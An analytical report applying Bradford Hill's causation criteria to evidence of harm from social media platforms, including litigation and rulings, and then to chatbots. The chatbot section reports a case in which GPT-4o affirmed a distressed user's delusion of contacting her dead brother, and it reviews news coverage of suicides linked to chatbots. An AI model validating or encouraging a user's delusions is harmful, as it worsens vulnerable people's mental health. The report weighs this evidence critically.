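# The Bradford Hill criteria for causation applied to evidence of AI harms

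## Hill's nine viewpoints and how they work

The Bradford Hill criteria are nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an exposure causes a disease or is only associated with it. Austin Bradford Hill, the English statistician whose studies with Richard Doll did much to show that smoking causes lung cancer, set them out in a lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine in January 1965. Epidemiologists have since applied them to drugs, diets and industrial dusts. Researchers, campaigners and expert witnesses now also apply them to social media platforms, particularly to the recommender algorithms that select and rank what each user sees. Similar reasoning is starting to appear in arguments about chatbots. People making these arguments can easily confuse three questions: whether a harm is associated with a system, whether the system causes it, and whether the evidence is good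 enough to act on.

Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, was speaking to specialists in occupational medicine, who seldom have an experiment to go on. They notice a respiratory illness among people who work in a particular dust, and have to decide when they may pass from the "observed association to a verdict of causation". For anyone trying to prevent disease, he thought, the decisive question is whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurs. He declined to discuss what philosophers mean by a cause. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, reads this as a counterfactual idea of causation, in which the effect of an exposure on a person is the difference between what happens to that person with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers compare exposed people with unexposed people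 and hope the two groups are otherwise alike.

An association means only that two things occur together more often than chance would explain, and often the suspected cause is not responsible. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the possible reasons for an association with a deliberately simplified case, drinking and active tuberculosis. Alcohol may weaken the immune system and so bring on the disease. Overcrowded housing may instead lead people to drink and also give them tuberculosis. Housing would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the exposure and the outcome and so can create an association without causation. Or the disease may come first and isolate patients, leading them to drink, which would be reverse causation. Mistakes in choosing or measuring the people in a study can also produce an association.

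Epidemiologists usually express the size of an association as a risk ratio, which is the risk of the outcome among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. A ratio of 1 means no association. They hope to learn from it whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm in a population, which is called general causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, distinguishes this from specific causation, which is whether the exposure caused a particular person's disease. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but a given smoker's lung cancer may still have had another cause. Hill's viewpoints (his word; he never called them criteria) bear on general causation.

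### Strength, and the arithmetic of smoking

Hill put the strength of the association first. In the eighteenth century, Percivall Pott could attribute scrotal cancer to chimney sweeping because the disease was so much more common among sweeps. Even in the early twentieth century, sweeps died from it at about 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils. A large ratio counts against confounding because any hidden factor that produced it would have to be so closely associated with the exposure that someone should have noticed it.

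His main example came from British doctors, whose deaths from lung cancer he and Doll had followed.

| Cigarettes a day | Deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Extra deaths compared with non-smokers | Ratio to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | – | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 0.50 | about 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 1.32 | about 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 2.20 | about 32 |

Hill argued that the ratios between death rates are far more informative than the differences for deciding whether smoking is a cause. The differences give the number of deaths that smoking adds, if it is a cause. Some critics held that only the differences mattered, and these look small, at about two extra deaths a year per thousand heavy smokers. Hill also found a small difference and a large ratio in John Snow's figures for the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Customers of the company that supplied polluted water suffered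 71 deaths per 10,000 houses, which is not many, but this was about 14 times the rate of 5 among customers of its cleaner rival.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. If an unmeasured confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most *a*, and is at most *b* times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). Their example is a Brazilian study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The investigators had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking made such deaths four times as likely, and twice as many formula-feeding mothers smoked, the factor would be 4 × 2/(4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a ratio of about 2.4, so confounding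 of that strength could not account for the whole association.

To avoid having to guess *a* and *b*, one can set them equal and find how large both must be to explain away the observed ratio, RR, entirely. Solving *a*²/(2*a* − 1) = RR for *a* gives the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the infants, the E-value is a little over 7. For smoking, Hill's lower figure for cigarette smokers as a whole was a ratio of 9, which gives an E-value of 9 + √(9 × 8), or about 17.5. To explain that ratio fully, an unknown trait would have to be 17.5 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and also multiply the risk of lung cancer 17.5 times. (A trait with a weaker link to one of the two would need a stronger link to the other.) For coronary thrombosis, the death rate in smokers was at most twice that in non-smokers, which gives an E-value of at most about 3.4. Hill accepted that smoking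 was a cause here too, but conceded that alternatives, such as diet or lack of exercise, were much easier to think of. At a ratio of 1.2, the E-value is only 1.7.

The E-value refers to confounding beyond what the researchers have already adjusted for, so the same value means more in a study that adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that adjusted for none of them. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For the infants, that end is 1.8, which lowers the E-value to 3. The E-value doesn't account for measurement error, biased selection or researchers who report only their striking results. A low E-value means that the evidence for an effect is weak, but it isn't evidence that there is no effect. Hill similarly warned against dismissing slight associations, since few people who carry the meningococcus fall ill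 with meningitis, yet it causes the disease.

### From consistency to analogy

The second viewpoint is consistency, meaning whether different people have observed the association in different places, circumstances and times. Repeated findings make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out an error that every study shares. In an example Hill borrowed, researchers ask patients having peptic ulcer surgery about recent domestic crises and compare them with patients having hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him can put off the hernia operation, but he must still go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises however many times researchers repeat the survey. Methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to err in the same direction. Hill was impressed that 29 smoking studies that looked back at patients' habits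 and 7 that followed people forward in time had given broadly the same answer.

Hill's third viewpoint is specificity, which he illustrated with the nickel refiners of South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. Other cancers were about as common as expected, and deaths from all other causes came to 67, against an expected 72. Poverty or generally poor health would have raised deaths of many kinds, so the narrowness of the excess counts against such confounders. But Hill warned against overemphasizing specificity. Milk has carried scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis, dysentery and typhoid, so anyone who insisted on one cause for one disease would have wrongly ruled it out as a source.

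Temporality, the fourth viewpoint, helps rule out reverse causation. A diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat. Similarly, certain jobs may promote tuberculosis, or people already prone to it may choose those jobs. Timing can't rule out this last possibility, because the job does come before the illness even though it doesn't cause it.

The biological gradient, now usually called dose-response, is a steady change in the outcome with the amount of exposure. In the doctors' figures, deaths rise with each increase in the number of cigarettes smoked. Hill thought this added "a very great deal" to the comparison of smokers with non-smokers, because cause and effect explains the pattern simply. If light smokers had died at a higher rate than heavy smokers, the explanation would have had to be much more complicated.

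Plausibility and coherence both concern the fit with what is already known, and they are hard to tell apart. Höfler calls an association plausible if one can imagine a mechanism that would produce it, and coherent if it does not conflict with established facts. Hill was wary of demanding a mechanism, because the biology of the day may be wrong. A nineteenth-century essayist thought it absurd that a passenger on an emigrant ship might blame his typhus on vermin, but lice do spread the disease. Hill's examples of coherence included the rise of lung cancer alongside the rise of smoking over a generation. He valued laboratory evidence highly but would not let its absence cancel observations of people. Arsenic, for example, causes skin cancer in humans, though at the time nobody had shown this in any other animal.

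By experiment, Hill meant seeing what happens when someone intervenes, such as by clearing dust from a workshop or stopping smoking. If the disease then becomes rarer, this may be the strongest support for causation, because it comes closest to answering his decisive question. His refinery example fits here, though he did not list it under this heading. The refinery made certain changes in 1923, before anyone knew of the hazard, and no man who started there afterwards had developed cancer of the nose.

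Hill's last viewpoint is analogy. Once thalidomide and rubella were known to harm fetuses, he thought doctors would be right to accept "slighter but similar evidence" against another drug or virus in pregnancy.

### Two errors about the list

Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints "can be required as a *sine qua non*", and he made no exception for temporality. Writers sometimes credit him with one. For example, Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, report him as holding that none "except temporality" could be a requirement. Later authors added the exception, among them Höfler, who calls it "a point missed by Hill". It is logically sound, because an illness cannot cause an exposure that came before it. It is less straightforward as a requirement for evidence, because when a disease develops slowly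 it may be impossible to tell which came first, and Hill's refusal to lay down a rule still makes sense in that situation.

The US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964, a year before Hill's lecture, so it did not apply his list. In *Criteria for Judgment*, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health named five criteria of its own: consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence. The committee added, much as Hill would, that none of them was an "all-sufficient basis for judgment". Hill extended the list to nine, but Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, found that the committee's "coherence" already included dose-response and biological plausibility. Only experiment and analogy had no obvious place in the committee's list.

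Parascandola and colleagues also examined how the criteria were used in practice, in the 1964 report and its 1982 successor. Both reports relied mainly on strength and coherence, and in some cases did not mention temporality or specificity. Neither report declared smoking a cause of any cancer for which the pooled odds ratio (a measure similar to the risk ratio) was below 3. The 1964 report therefore left out cancers of the oesophagus and the bladder, with odds ratios of about 2.4 and 2.3, and the 1982 report still left out bladder cancer. Later evidence has clearly linked smoking to both. Heavy reliance on strength protects against false alarms, but it also delays the recognition of causes whose effects are moderate.

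### Revisions and defences

Shimonovich and colleagues compared each viewpoint with three newer tools. Causal diagrams use arrows to show what the researcher thinks affects what. Component-cause models treat a disease as the result of several factors acting together, none of them enough alone. GRADE is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. The comparison gave the most support to strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment, though strength means little until one has considered what confounding could remain.

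Shimonovich and colleagues doubt that a dose-response gradient deserves as much credit as GRADE gives it. GRADE allows reviewers to rate observational evidence more highly when they find a gradient, on the ground that confounding is then less likely. But a gradient rules out only those confounders that do not rise with the dose. In the tuberculosis example, if people in more crowded housing drink more, disease will rise step by step with drinking even if alcohol has no effect. On consistency, they agree with GRADE, whose users mark evidence down for unexplained differences between studies but give no extra credit for agreement, which may come from a shared bias.

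Shimonovich and colleagues recommend replacing specificity with negative controls, which are outcomes that the exposure could not affect but the suspected confounder would. Suppose a study links alcohol to tuberculosis, and overcrowding is the suspected confounder. Head lice can serve as a negative control because overcrowding may spread them and drinking does not. If drinkers still have more lice after the researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has failed and the tuberculosis result is suspect too. Höfler describes a similar test for bicycle helmets. Helmets should prevent head injuries but not broken legs, so if helmet wearers also break fewer legs, they are probably just more careful riders. Negative controls keep the useful part of Hill's third viewpoint without assuming that a cause has a single effect. However, good ones are hard to find because most confounders and exposures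 affect many things. Shimonovich and colleagues could find no clear use for coherence or analogy. They call all these findings preliminary.

Others object mainly to how people use the list as a whole. Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025), in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, complain that researchers still treat it as something to be "scored and summed". Höfler goes further, arguing that most of the viewpoints require a theory of the entire causal system, and that when the system is complicated and poorly understood, deciding whether a viewpoint applies is close to tossing a coin. This is a serious problem for studying any exposure that affects people through their moods, friendships and habits.

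The best defence of the viewpoints is a modest one, made by Ward (2009) in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*. He grants that nobody can deduce causation from them, and that even together they support only weak conclusions. He treats them as aids to finding the best available explanation and to picking out associations that deserve more rigorous study. This is close to Hill's own claim that they help people decide whether there is "any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect". Understood this way, the list survives most of the criticism, because its value lies in the rival explanations it brings to mind, and a researcher learns very little from counting how many viewpoints are satisfied.

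### The case for action

Hill ended by discussing how the consequences of being wrong about causation should affect decisions. He thought scientists should judge the evidence on its merits, without regard to those consequences, but that people who must then decide what to do will, and should, apply "differential standards". He said relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do no great harm. Fair evidence would be enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. But it would take very strong evidence to justify making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they like.

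Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, think that this neglected last page matters more than the famous list. They reasonably object to the first example because it dismisses what pregnant women might want and asserts without argument that little is at stake. The principle holds up better. Suppose that an intervention costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* if the exposure is a cause. On average, it is worth doing when the probability of causation exceeds *C*/*H*. Hill wrote down no such formula, but it reproduces his ordering. If a chemical is easy to replace, an even chance that it is harmful may be ample reason to replace it, while a costly ban requires near certainty or a very large harm to prevent. It also follows that proof of causation is neither necessary to justify action nor sufficient to justify a ban. Hill accepted that all scientific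 work is incomplete, but denied that this frees anyone to ignore what they already know.

That knowledge has to include an association, because the nine viewpoints apply only once observations have revealed one that is, in Hill's phrase, "perfectly clear-cut" and beyond the play of chance. Scientists and courts often forget this condition, according to the law review article *The Bradford Hill Criteria* (2013). Analogy does not remove the requirement. Hill used it to justify accepting less evidence against a second drug, but some evidence about that drug still had to exist. The method therefore cannot assess harms that have not yet occurred. Someone who fears harm from a future AI system has to argue from other grounds, such as experiments on present systems or an account of how the harm would come about.

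## Population studies and court rulings on social media platforms

Social media platforms meet Hill's starting condition, at least for adolescents, because surveys have repeatedly found more depression and anxiety among those who use them most. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who runs an addiction clinic at Stanford, goes through all nine of Hill's viewpoints in her essay *Applying The Bradford Hill Criteria To Social Media Use*. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch published it in their newsletter, After Babel, and Rausch added research examples under each viewpoint. They wrote in their introduction that they did not claim to have established causation, which would require a review of all the relevant studies. Lembke called the essay a brief primer but ended it by pointing to "a probable causal contribution". She is also an expert witness for young people suing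 the platforms.

### How strong the association is

As evidence of strength, Rausch cites Kelly and colleagues (2018), who studied 10,904 UK 14-year-olds. By his account, girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were three times as likely to be depressed as those who did not use it, and boys were twice as likely. He also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Liu and colleagues (2022), which covered 27 studies and 55,340 adolescents. In it, the risk of depression was 13% higher for each extra daily hour on social media. Another of the plaintiffs' experts, the paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, relied partly on a survey of American high-school students. Frequent users in that survey were 35% more likely to report persistent sadness, according to *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on the expert evidence. The E-values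 measure how strong a confounder would have to be to fully account for each figure.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Depression in UK girls, over five hours a day against none | 3 | 5.4 |
| Depression in UK boys, over five hours a day against none | 2 | 3.4 |
| Persistent sadness in US students, frequent users against others | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| Depression in adolescents, each extra daily hour | 1.13 | 1.5 |

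The boys' ratio is about the same as the one for smoking and coronary thrombosis, which Hill accepted as causal. None of the ratios here is close to the one for smoking and lung cancer, which has an E-value of 17.5. Hill's critics also had no good candidate for a hidden trait strong enough to explain that ratio, whereas earlier unhappiness is an obvious candidate here. If earlier unhappiness makes depression at 14 ten times as likely, and is three times as common among the heaviest users as among non-users, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of 10 × 3/(10 + 3 − 1) = 2.5. That would bring the girls' ratio down to 1.2 and could account for all of the boys'. These numbers are hypothetical but plausible, because earlier depression strongly predicts later depression. Rausch mentions no adjustment for it.

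The association is much weaker across the whole range of use. Hancock and colleagues (2022), whom Rausch cites for consistency, combined 226 studies from 2006 to 2018 and found a correlation of .12 between social media use and depression, with a confidence interval from .07 to .17. (A correlation of 0 means no linear association and 1 a perfect one.) Squaring .12 shows that about 1.4% of the variation in depression goes with variation in use. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54% of the heavier-using half would score above the median for depression, compared with 46% of the lighter-using half. These figures and the threefold ratio may describe much the same data, because the ratio compares only the two extremes of use, and only among girls. Rausch notes that the association is generally larger for girls and that Hancock and colleagues did not separate the sexes.

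Hancock and colleagues found no difference between regions of the world, so chance is a poor explanation. But many studies ask teenagers to estimate their own use and describe their mood. If unhappy teenagers remember or report their use differently, repeating the survey in another country will reproduce the mistake, as it would in Hill's example of the ulcer patients.

### Timing and dose

Lembke accepts that timing is hard to establish for mental illness, which often begins slowly and comes and goes. She also thinks the effect may run in both directions, as it does with drugs, which psychiatric patients are more likely to take and which can make their symptoms worse. (She quotes Hill as saying that exposure must come before disease for causation to exist, but the words are from the American judges' reference guide.)

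The essay's best evidence against simple reverse causation is one of Rausch's examples, a study by Primack and colleagues (2021). They recruited 990 adults aged 18 to 30 who were not depressed and followed them for six months. Those who used social media more at the start were more likely to become depressed, while people who were depressed at the start did not go on to increase their use. Rausch also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Ahmed and colleagues that found the same pattern. These results are stronger evidence than even many one-time surveys. However, "not depressed" covers everyone below a cut-off, including people just short of a diagnosis. If people whose mood was already slipping also spent more time online, the use would come before the diagnosis without causing it. The participants were also adults, and most of the argument is about younger teenagers.

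Lembke calls the evidence for dose-response "robust". If the 13% from Liu and colleagues compounds with each hour, five hours a day would raise the risk by a factor of about 1.8, close to the boys' ratio in the UK study. But prior distress could produce the same gradient if unhappier teenagers spend longer online, just as crowded housing could in the tuberculosis example. Reverse causation would also produce it. Random errors in self-reported hours usually make a gradient look flatter than it is, but it would look steeper if depressed teenagers tend to overestimate their use.

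Lembke doubts that the gradient begins at zero, and thinks a small amount of social media may be harmless or even beneficial. She compares it with alcohol, where moderate drinkers appear healthier than abstainers partly because some abstainers quit when they fell ill. If she is right, the 13% can't apply to the first hour. The comparison also casts some doubt on the ratios of 2 and 3, since 14-year-olds who use no social media may be unusual in ways that affect their mental health. For example, they may have attentive parents, have few friends, or have left a platform after being bullied.

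### The other viewpoints

Specificity adds little to the case. Hill used the term to mean that an exposure is associated with a few particular diseases. Researchers have linked social media to depression, anxiety, eating disorders, self-harm and poor sleep, but an unhappy home would be expected to produce the same problems. Lembke instead takes specificity to mean the absence of other explanations for the rise in teenage mental illness, and Rausch cites the psychologist Jean Twenge, who considered thirteen alternatives and thought none sufficient. Lembke concedes that specificity "may not be fully achievable".

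On plausibility, she argues that likes, notifications and endless feeds act on the brain's reward system and so encourage compulsive use. Rausch cites Maza and colleagues (2023), who scanned the brains of 169 American schoolchildren over three years and found that those who checked social media habitually developed different responses to the prospect of social reward. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist who worked on the study and is another of the plaintiffs' experts, told *The New York Times*, "We can't make causal claims that social media is changing the brain". The scans make a mechanism easier to imagine, but the children who became habitual checkers may have differed in other ways.

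Rausch cites an example of coherence modelled on Hill's, the rise in anxiety and depression among adolescents, especially girls, as smartphones and Instagram spread in the early 2010s. For the analogy criterion, Lembke compares heavy social media use with drug addiction, since some of her patients crave social media, can't control their use and suffer withdrawal when they stop.

Evidence from her own clinic has persuaded her most. Patients who give up social media usually feel worse for 10 to 14 days and, if they last four weeks, often feel better than they have for a long time. This is what Hill meant by experiment, but without a comparison group it can't separate the effect of stopping from ordinary recovery. That is a particular problem because people tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst. Rausch adds a randomised trial by Davis and colleagues (2024), in which distressed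 students who cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious. Such trials, including those that pay people to deactivate their accounts, are better evidence than the surveys.

A more general weakness is that the support for different viewpoints comes from different people and exposures, although Hill intended all nine to be applied to one association at a time. The figures for strength come from UK 14-year-olds, those for timing come from adults up to age 30, and the trial studied students who were already distressed. One of the studies under analogy measured all screen use. Each viewpoint can therefore appear satisfied even if no single association satisfies most of them.

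### The National Academies and the vulnerable minority

A 2024 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which the platforms quoted to the Los Angeles Superior Court, was more cautious. It concluded that the research does not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health "at the population level". Gary Goldfield, a research scientist testifying for the plaintiffs, replied that he had read the report and disagreed with its conclusions and methods. Telzer said she had become more confident since 2023 because newer longitudinal and experimental studies showed a causal link with depression. Yet a 2025 paper she co-wrote still described the associations between adolescents' social media use and well-being as "inconclusive".

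A better reply in Lembke's essay is that an effect may be weak in the general population and strong in a vulnerable minority. Suppose heavy use doubles the risk of depression for one adolescent in ten and doesn't affect the rest. If everyone had the same risk beforehand, the risk ratio for the whole population would be only 1.1, with an E-value of about 1.4, and no survey could reliably distinguish that from confounding. The Academies' conclusion is therefore compatible with serious harm to some teenagers.

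But this reply makes the evidence harder to interpret. Lembke considers teenagers who already have psychiatric disorders the most vulnerable, and they are also the most likely to turn to social media because they are unwell. Researchers would have to identify these teenagers before measuring their social media use, and then compare the heavy users with equally unwell teenagers who are not heavy users.

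### Separating the algorithm from the content

Even if heavy use does cause depression, a study that records only hours of use can't separate the effect of the recommender algorithm from the effects of everything else that happens in those hours. An hour on a platform may include messages to friends, posts from people the user has chosen to follow and videos that the software has picked, and it takes time away from something else, often sleep. Two teenagers with the same hours may have had very different exposure to recommendations.

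The platforms' lawyers asked the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, another expert for the plaintiffs, whether any study had shown people the same posts with different features. She could not name one, and said this was mainly because content is "sort of intertwined with the features". This difficulty is partly inherent to recommender algorithms, because they act by choosing content and much of their effect must come through what they choose. If an algorithm shows a distressed girl one video about self-harm after another, both the videos and the selection contribute to the result. A fair test would keep the same stock of available posts and change only how the software selects and ranks them.

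This matters in court because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California cases, held that a company can still be liable if its design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if the harm would not have happened without the content. This is a reasonable account of causation, since most events have several causes. She was less convincing when she wrote that studies which ignore content tend to suggest that the harm is "content neutral" and so comes from design. A study that doesn't record what people saw averages over everything they saw, so it is no evidence that the harm came from the design rather than the content.

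Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, allowed a narrower set of claims. She listed them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by a Kentucky school district. Plaintiffs may sue over weak age checks and parental controls, the lack of optional time limits, obstacles to deleting an account, and appearance filters. They may not base a design claim on endless feeds, the timing of notifications, or the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement, though she left open whether companies had a duty to warn about such features. A federal plaintiff could therefore win without proving anything about recommender algorithms, and could not use even excellent evidence against them to support a design claim.

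### Judge Kuhl's ruling on the experts

On 22 September 2025 Kuhl ruled on the platforms' attempt to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. She let ten of them testify (Mekelburg, 2025, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*), though none could discuss the companies' intent. One of them, former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, may say that certain features encourage excessive use but not that they cause mental illness. Kuhl excluded the eleventh, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who self-harm. Rubaek had not reviewed the research systematically, and Kuhl held that experience in treating patients did not qualify her to say how notifications affect adolescents in general.

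The sharpest dispute over Hill's viewpoints concerned Goldfield, who had reviewed five years of meta-analyses and applied the nine viewpoints to the results. He called the viewpoints a "validated epidemiological model" for inferring causation from correlations, which is far more than Hill claimed. The companies objected that he had lumped together different harms and different platforms. Kuhl replied that this criticized his conclusions, not his method. The plaintiffs alleged a wide range of harms, and the companies had not shown that psychiatrists always analyse disorders separately or that the platforms were too different to study together. Christakis had defended pooling the platforms by pointing out that health warnings do not distinguish between brands of cigarettes.

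The companies relied on a 2023 federal case about acetaminophen (paracetamol), in which families claimed that the drug had caused autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children exposed to it before birth. The plaintiffs' experts had analysed the two conditions together with other disorders of development. The judge found that this had "obscured instead of informing the inquiry on causation" and excluded the experts. Kuhl found the case different because the families were suing over only two conditions, few studies linked either condition to the drug, and the judge had found many other faults in the analysis.

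The companies also cited the 2023 *Onglyza* decision, in which a California appeal court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He had relied on one trial whose investigators warned that the finding might be a false positive, and he admitted that it could have been due to chance. He disregarded human studies that found no association, and the courts faulted how he applied six of the nine viewpoints. Goldfield's broad review avoided those mistakes, so *Onglyza* did little to help the companies.

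Kuhl's distinctions are legally sound, but the scientific objection to pooling different harms is stronger than she allowed. Pooling can hide a large effect. If Hill had counted all deaths among nickel refiners together, he would have seen a rise of about a quarter instead of a sixteenfold excess of lung cancer. Pooling can also make a weak case look strong, because evidence on depression can satisfy one of Hill's viewpoints and evidence on sleep another. Twenge answered that the mental harms she studied are "highly correlated with each other", which supports treating some of them, but not all, as one condition.

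Twenge first learnt of the viewpoints from Lembke's essay, so their assessments agree but are not independent. The companies accused her of copying the essay. Twenge concluded that the evidence met all nine viewpoints, and Kuhl accepted that an expert who reaches that conclusion need not explain how much weight each one deserves. This is close to the scoring that Savitz and colleagues object to.

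California law sets a low bar for admitting expert testimony. A judge must exclude speculation and clearly unreliable opinions but may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies. An appeal court had already allowed an expert to testify that diesel exhaust had caused a lymphoma, although no published study had drawn that conclusion. Kuhl therefore left the companies to raise reverse causation, self-reported hours and the National Academies' report in cross-examination. Her ruling lets a jury hear the case for causation, but it is not evidence that the case is correct.

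### Federal rulings, a verdict and a settlement

Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the plaintiffs' evidence on general causation. Three defence lawyers objected in an article summarised in Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026). They argued that she had left questions of reliability to the jury, when the federal rule on experts, amended in 2023, requires a judge to decide them. The firm advises defendants and has an interest in stricter rules. The lawyers are right that general research on social media provides little evidence about particular features, though that may or may not justify keeping it from a jury. On 30 March 2026 Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. According to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026), this stopped the companies from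 presenting expert testimony that social media is not harmful to children.

By then a Los Angeles jury had decided the first of the California cases. Snap and TikTok had settled in January, and on 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed the plaintiff (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). She was a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict was about specific causation. Jurors had to decide whether negligent design was a substantial factor in one person's injuries, and they heard evidence about her life that surveys do not contain. The verdict does not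 measure how often platforms harm other users. Thousands of similar claims were still pending in Los Angeles that summer.

The largest case ended without a finding on causation. A coalition of states took Meta to trial in August before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had planned to use an advisory jury. According to Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, the states proposed a penalty of $1.4 trillion, Meta proposed $4 million, and the judge called both figures extreme. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, settling the claims of 47 states (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The settlement did not require the two sides to agree on whether the platforms cause depression.

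## Case reports and surveys on chatbots

The evidence against social media platforms comes mostly from surveys, but worries about chatbots began with individual patients and news stories, mainly about delusions and suicide. Surveys of depression followed. As late as February 2026, *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) stated that there were no epidemiological studies of chatbot users who become delusional. The evidence on delusions therefore did not meet Hill's starting condition, a clear association in a population, though his viewpoints can still help in judging how much weight the cases deserve. Psychiatrists writing about chatbots have generally not used his list, so matching their findings to it is this report's interpretation.

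### A patient who relapsed

One published case may look like strong evidence of causation. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but no previous psychosis. After 36 hours on call with little sleep, she began using GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. But it also listed traces of him online, described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging technology and, as she grew more convinced, assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication,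 and she went home after a week. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and three months later she was psychotic again.

The illness went away when the exposure stopped and came back when it resumed, which resembles what Hill meant by experiment. Drug safety specialists look for the same sequence when they suspect a side effect, because each patient serves as their own comparison. This patient's genes, upbringing and self-described tendency to "magical thinking" were the same throughout, so they can't explain why she was ill at one time and well at another. But much else changed at the same time, and the comparison can't rule out those changes as causes.

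| | First episode | Recovery | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chatbot conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | No |
| Stimulant for ADHD | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antidepressant | Yes | Reduced | Yes |
| Loss of sleep | Yes | Treated | Yes |

Stimulants and lack of sleep are both risk factors for psychosis, and stopping an antipsychotic can bring on a relapse, so the second episode would not be surprising even in someone who had never used a chatbot. Her account had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from it. They accept that this suggests the chatbot's role was coincidental. For the first episode, however, they had the chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusions to form. The logs are unusually good evidence of what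 she read and when, but they can't establish whether she would have become psychotic that night anyway.

Other case reports have similar problems. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The conversations began three months before she reached hospital, so the timing fits a causal role. But she also arrived with a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which could indicate a physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

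### Cases without a denominator

Far more people have read about such cases in newspapers than in journals. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with an outcome the reviewers could classify, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. A death was the subject of 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. These are counts of articles, so a suicide that five newspapers covered is counted five times.

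Most of the articles (45 of 61) attributed the harm mainly to the AI system's behaviour. Their wording was more cautious, with 33 using "alleged" and only five using "caused". But just 4 of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation, and only one relied on police or medical records. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers recorded legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits. Lawsuits give reporters documents and people to name, and uneventful conversations don't lead to lawsuits, so the worst outcomes are the most likely to reach the news.

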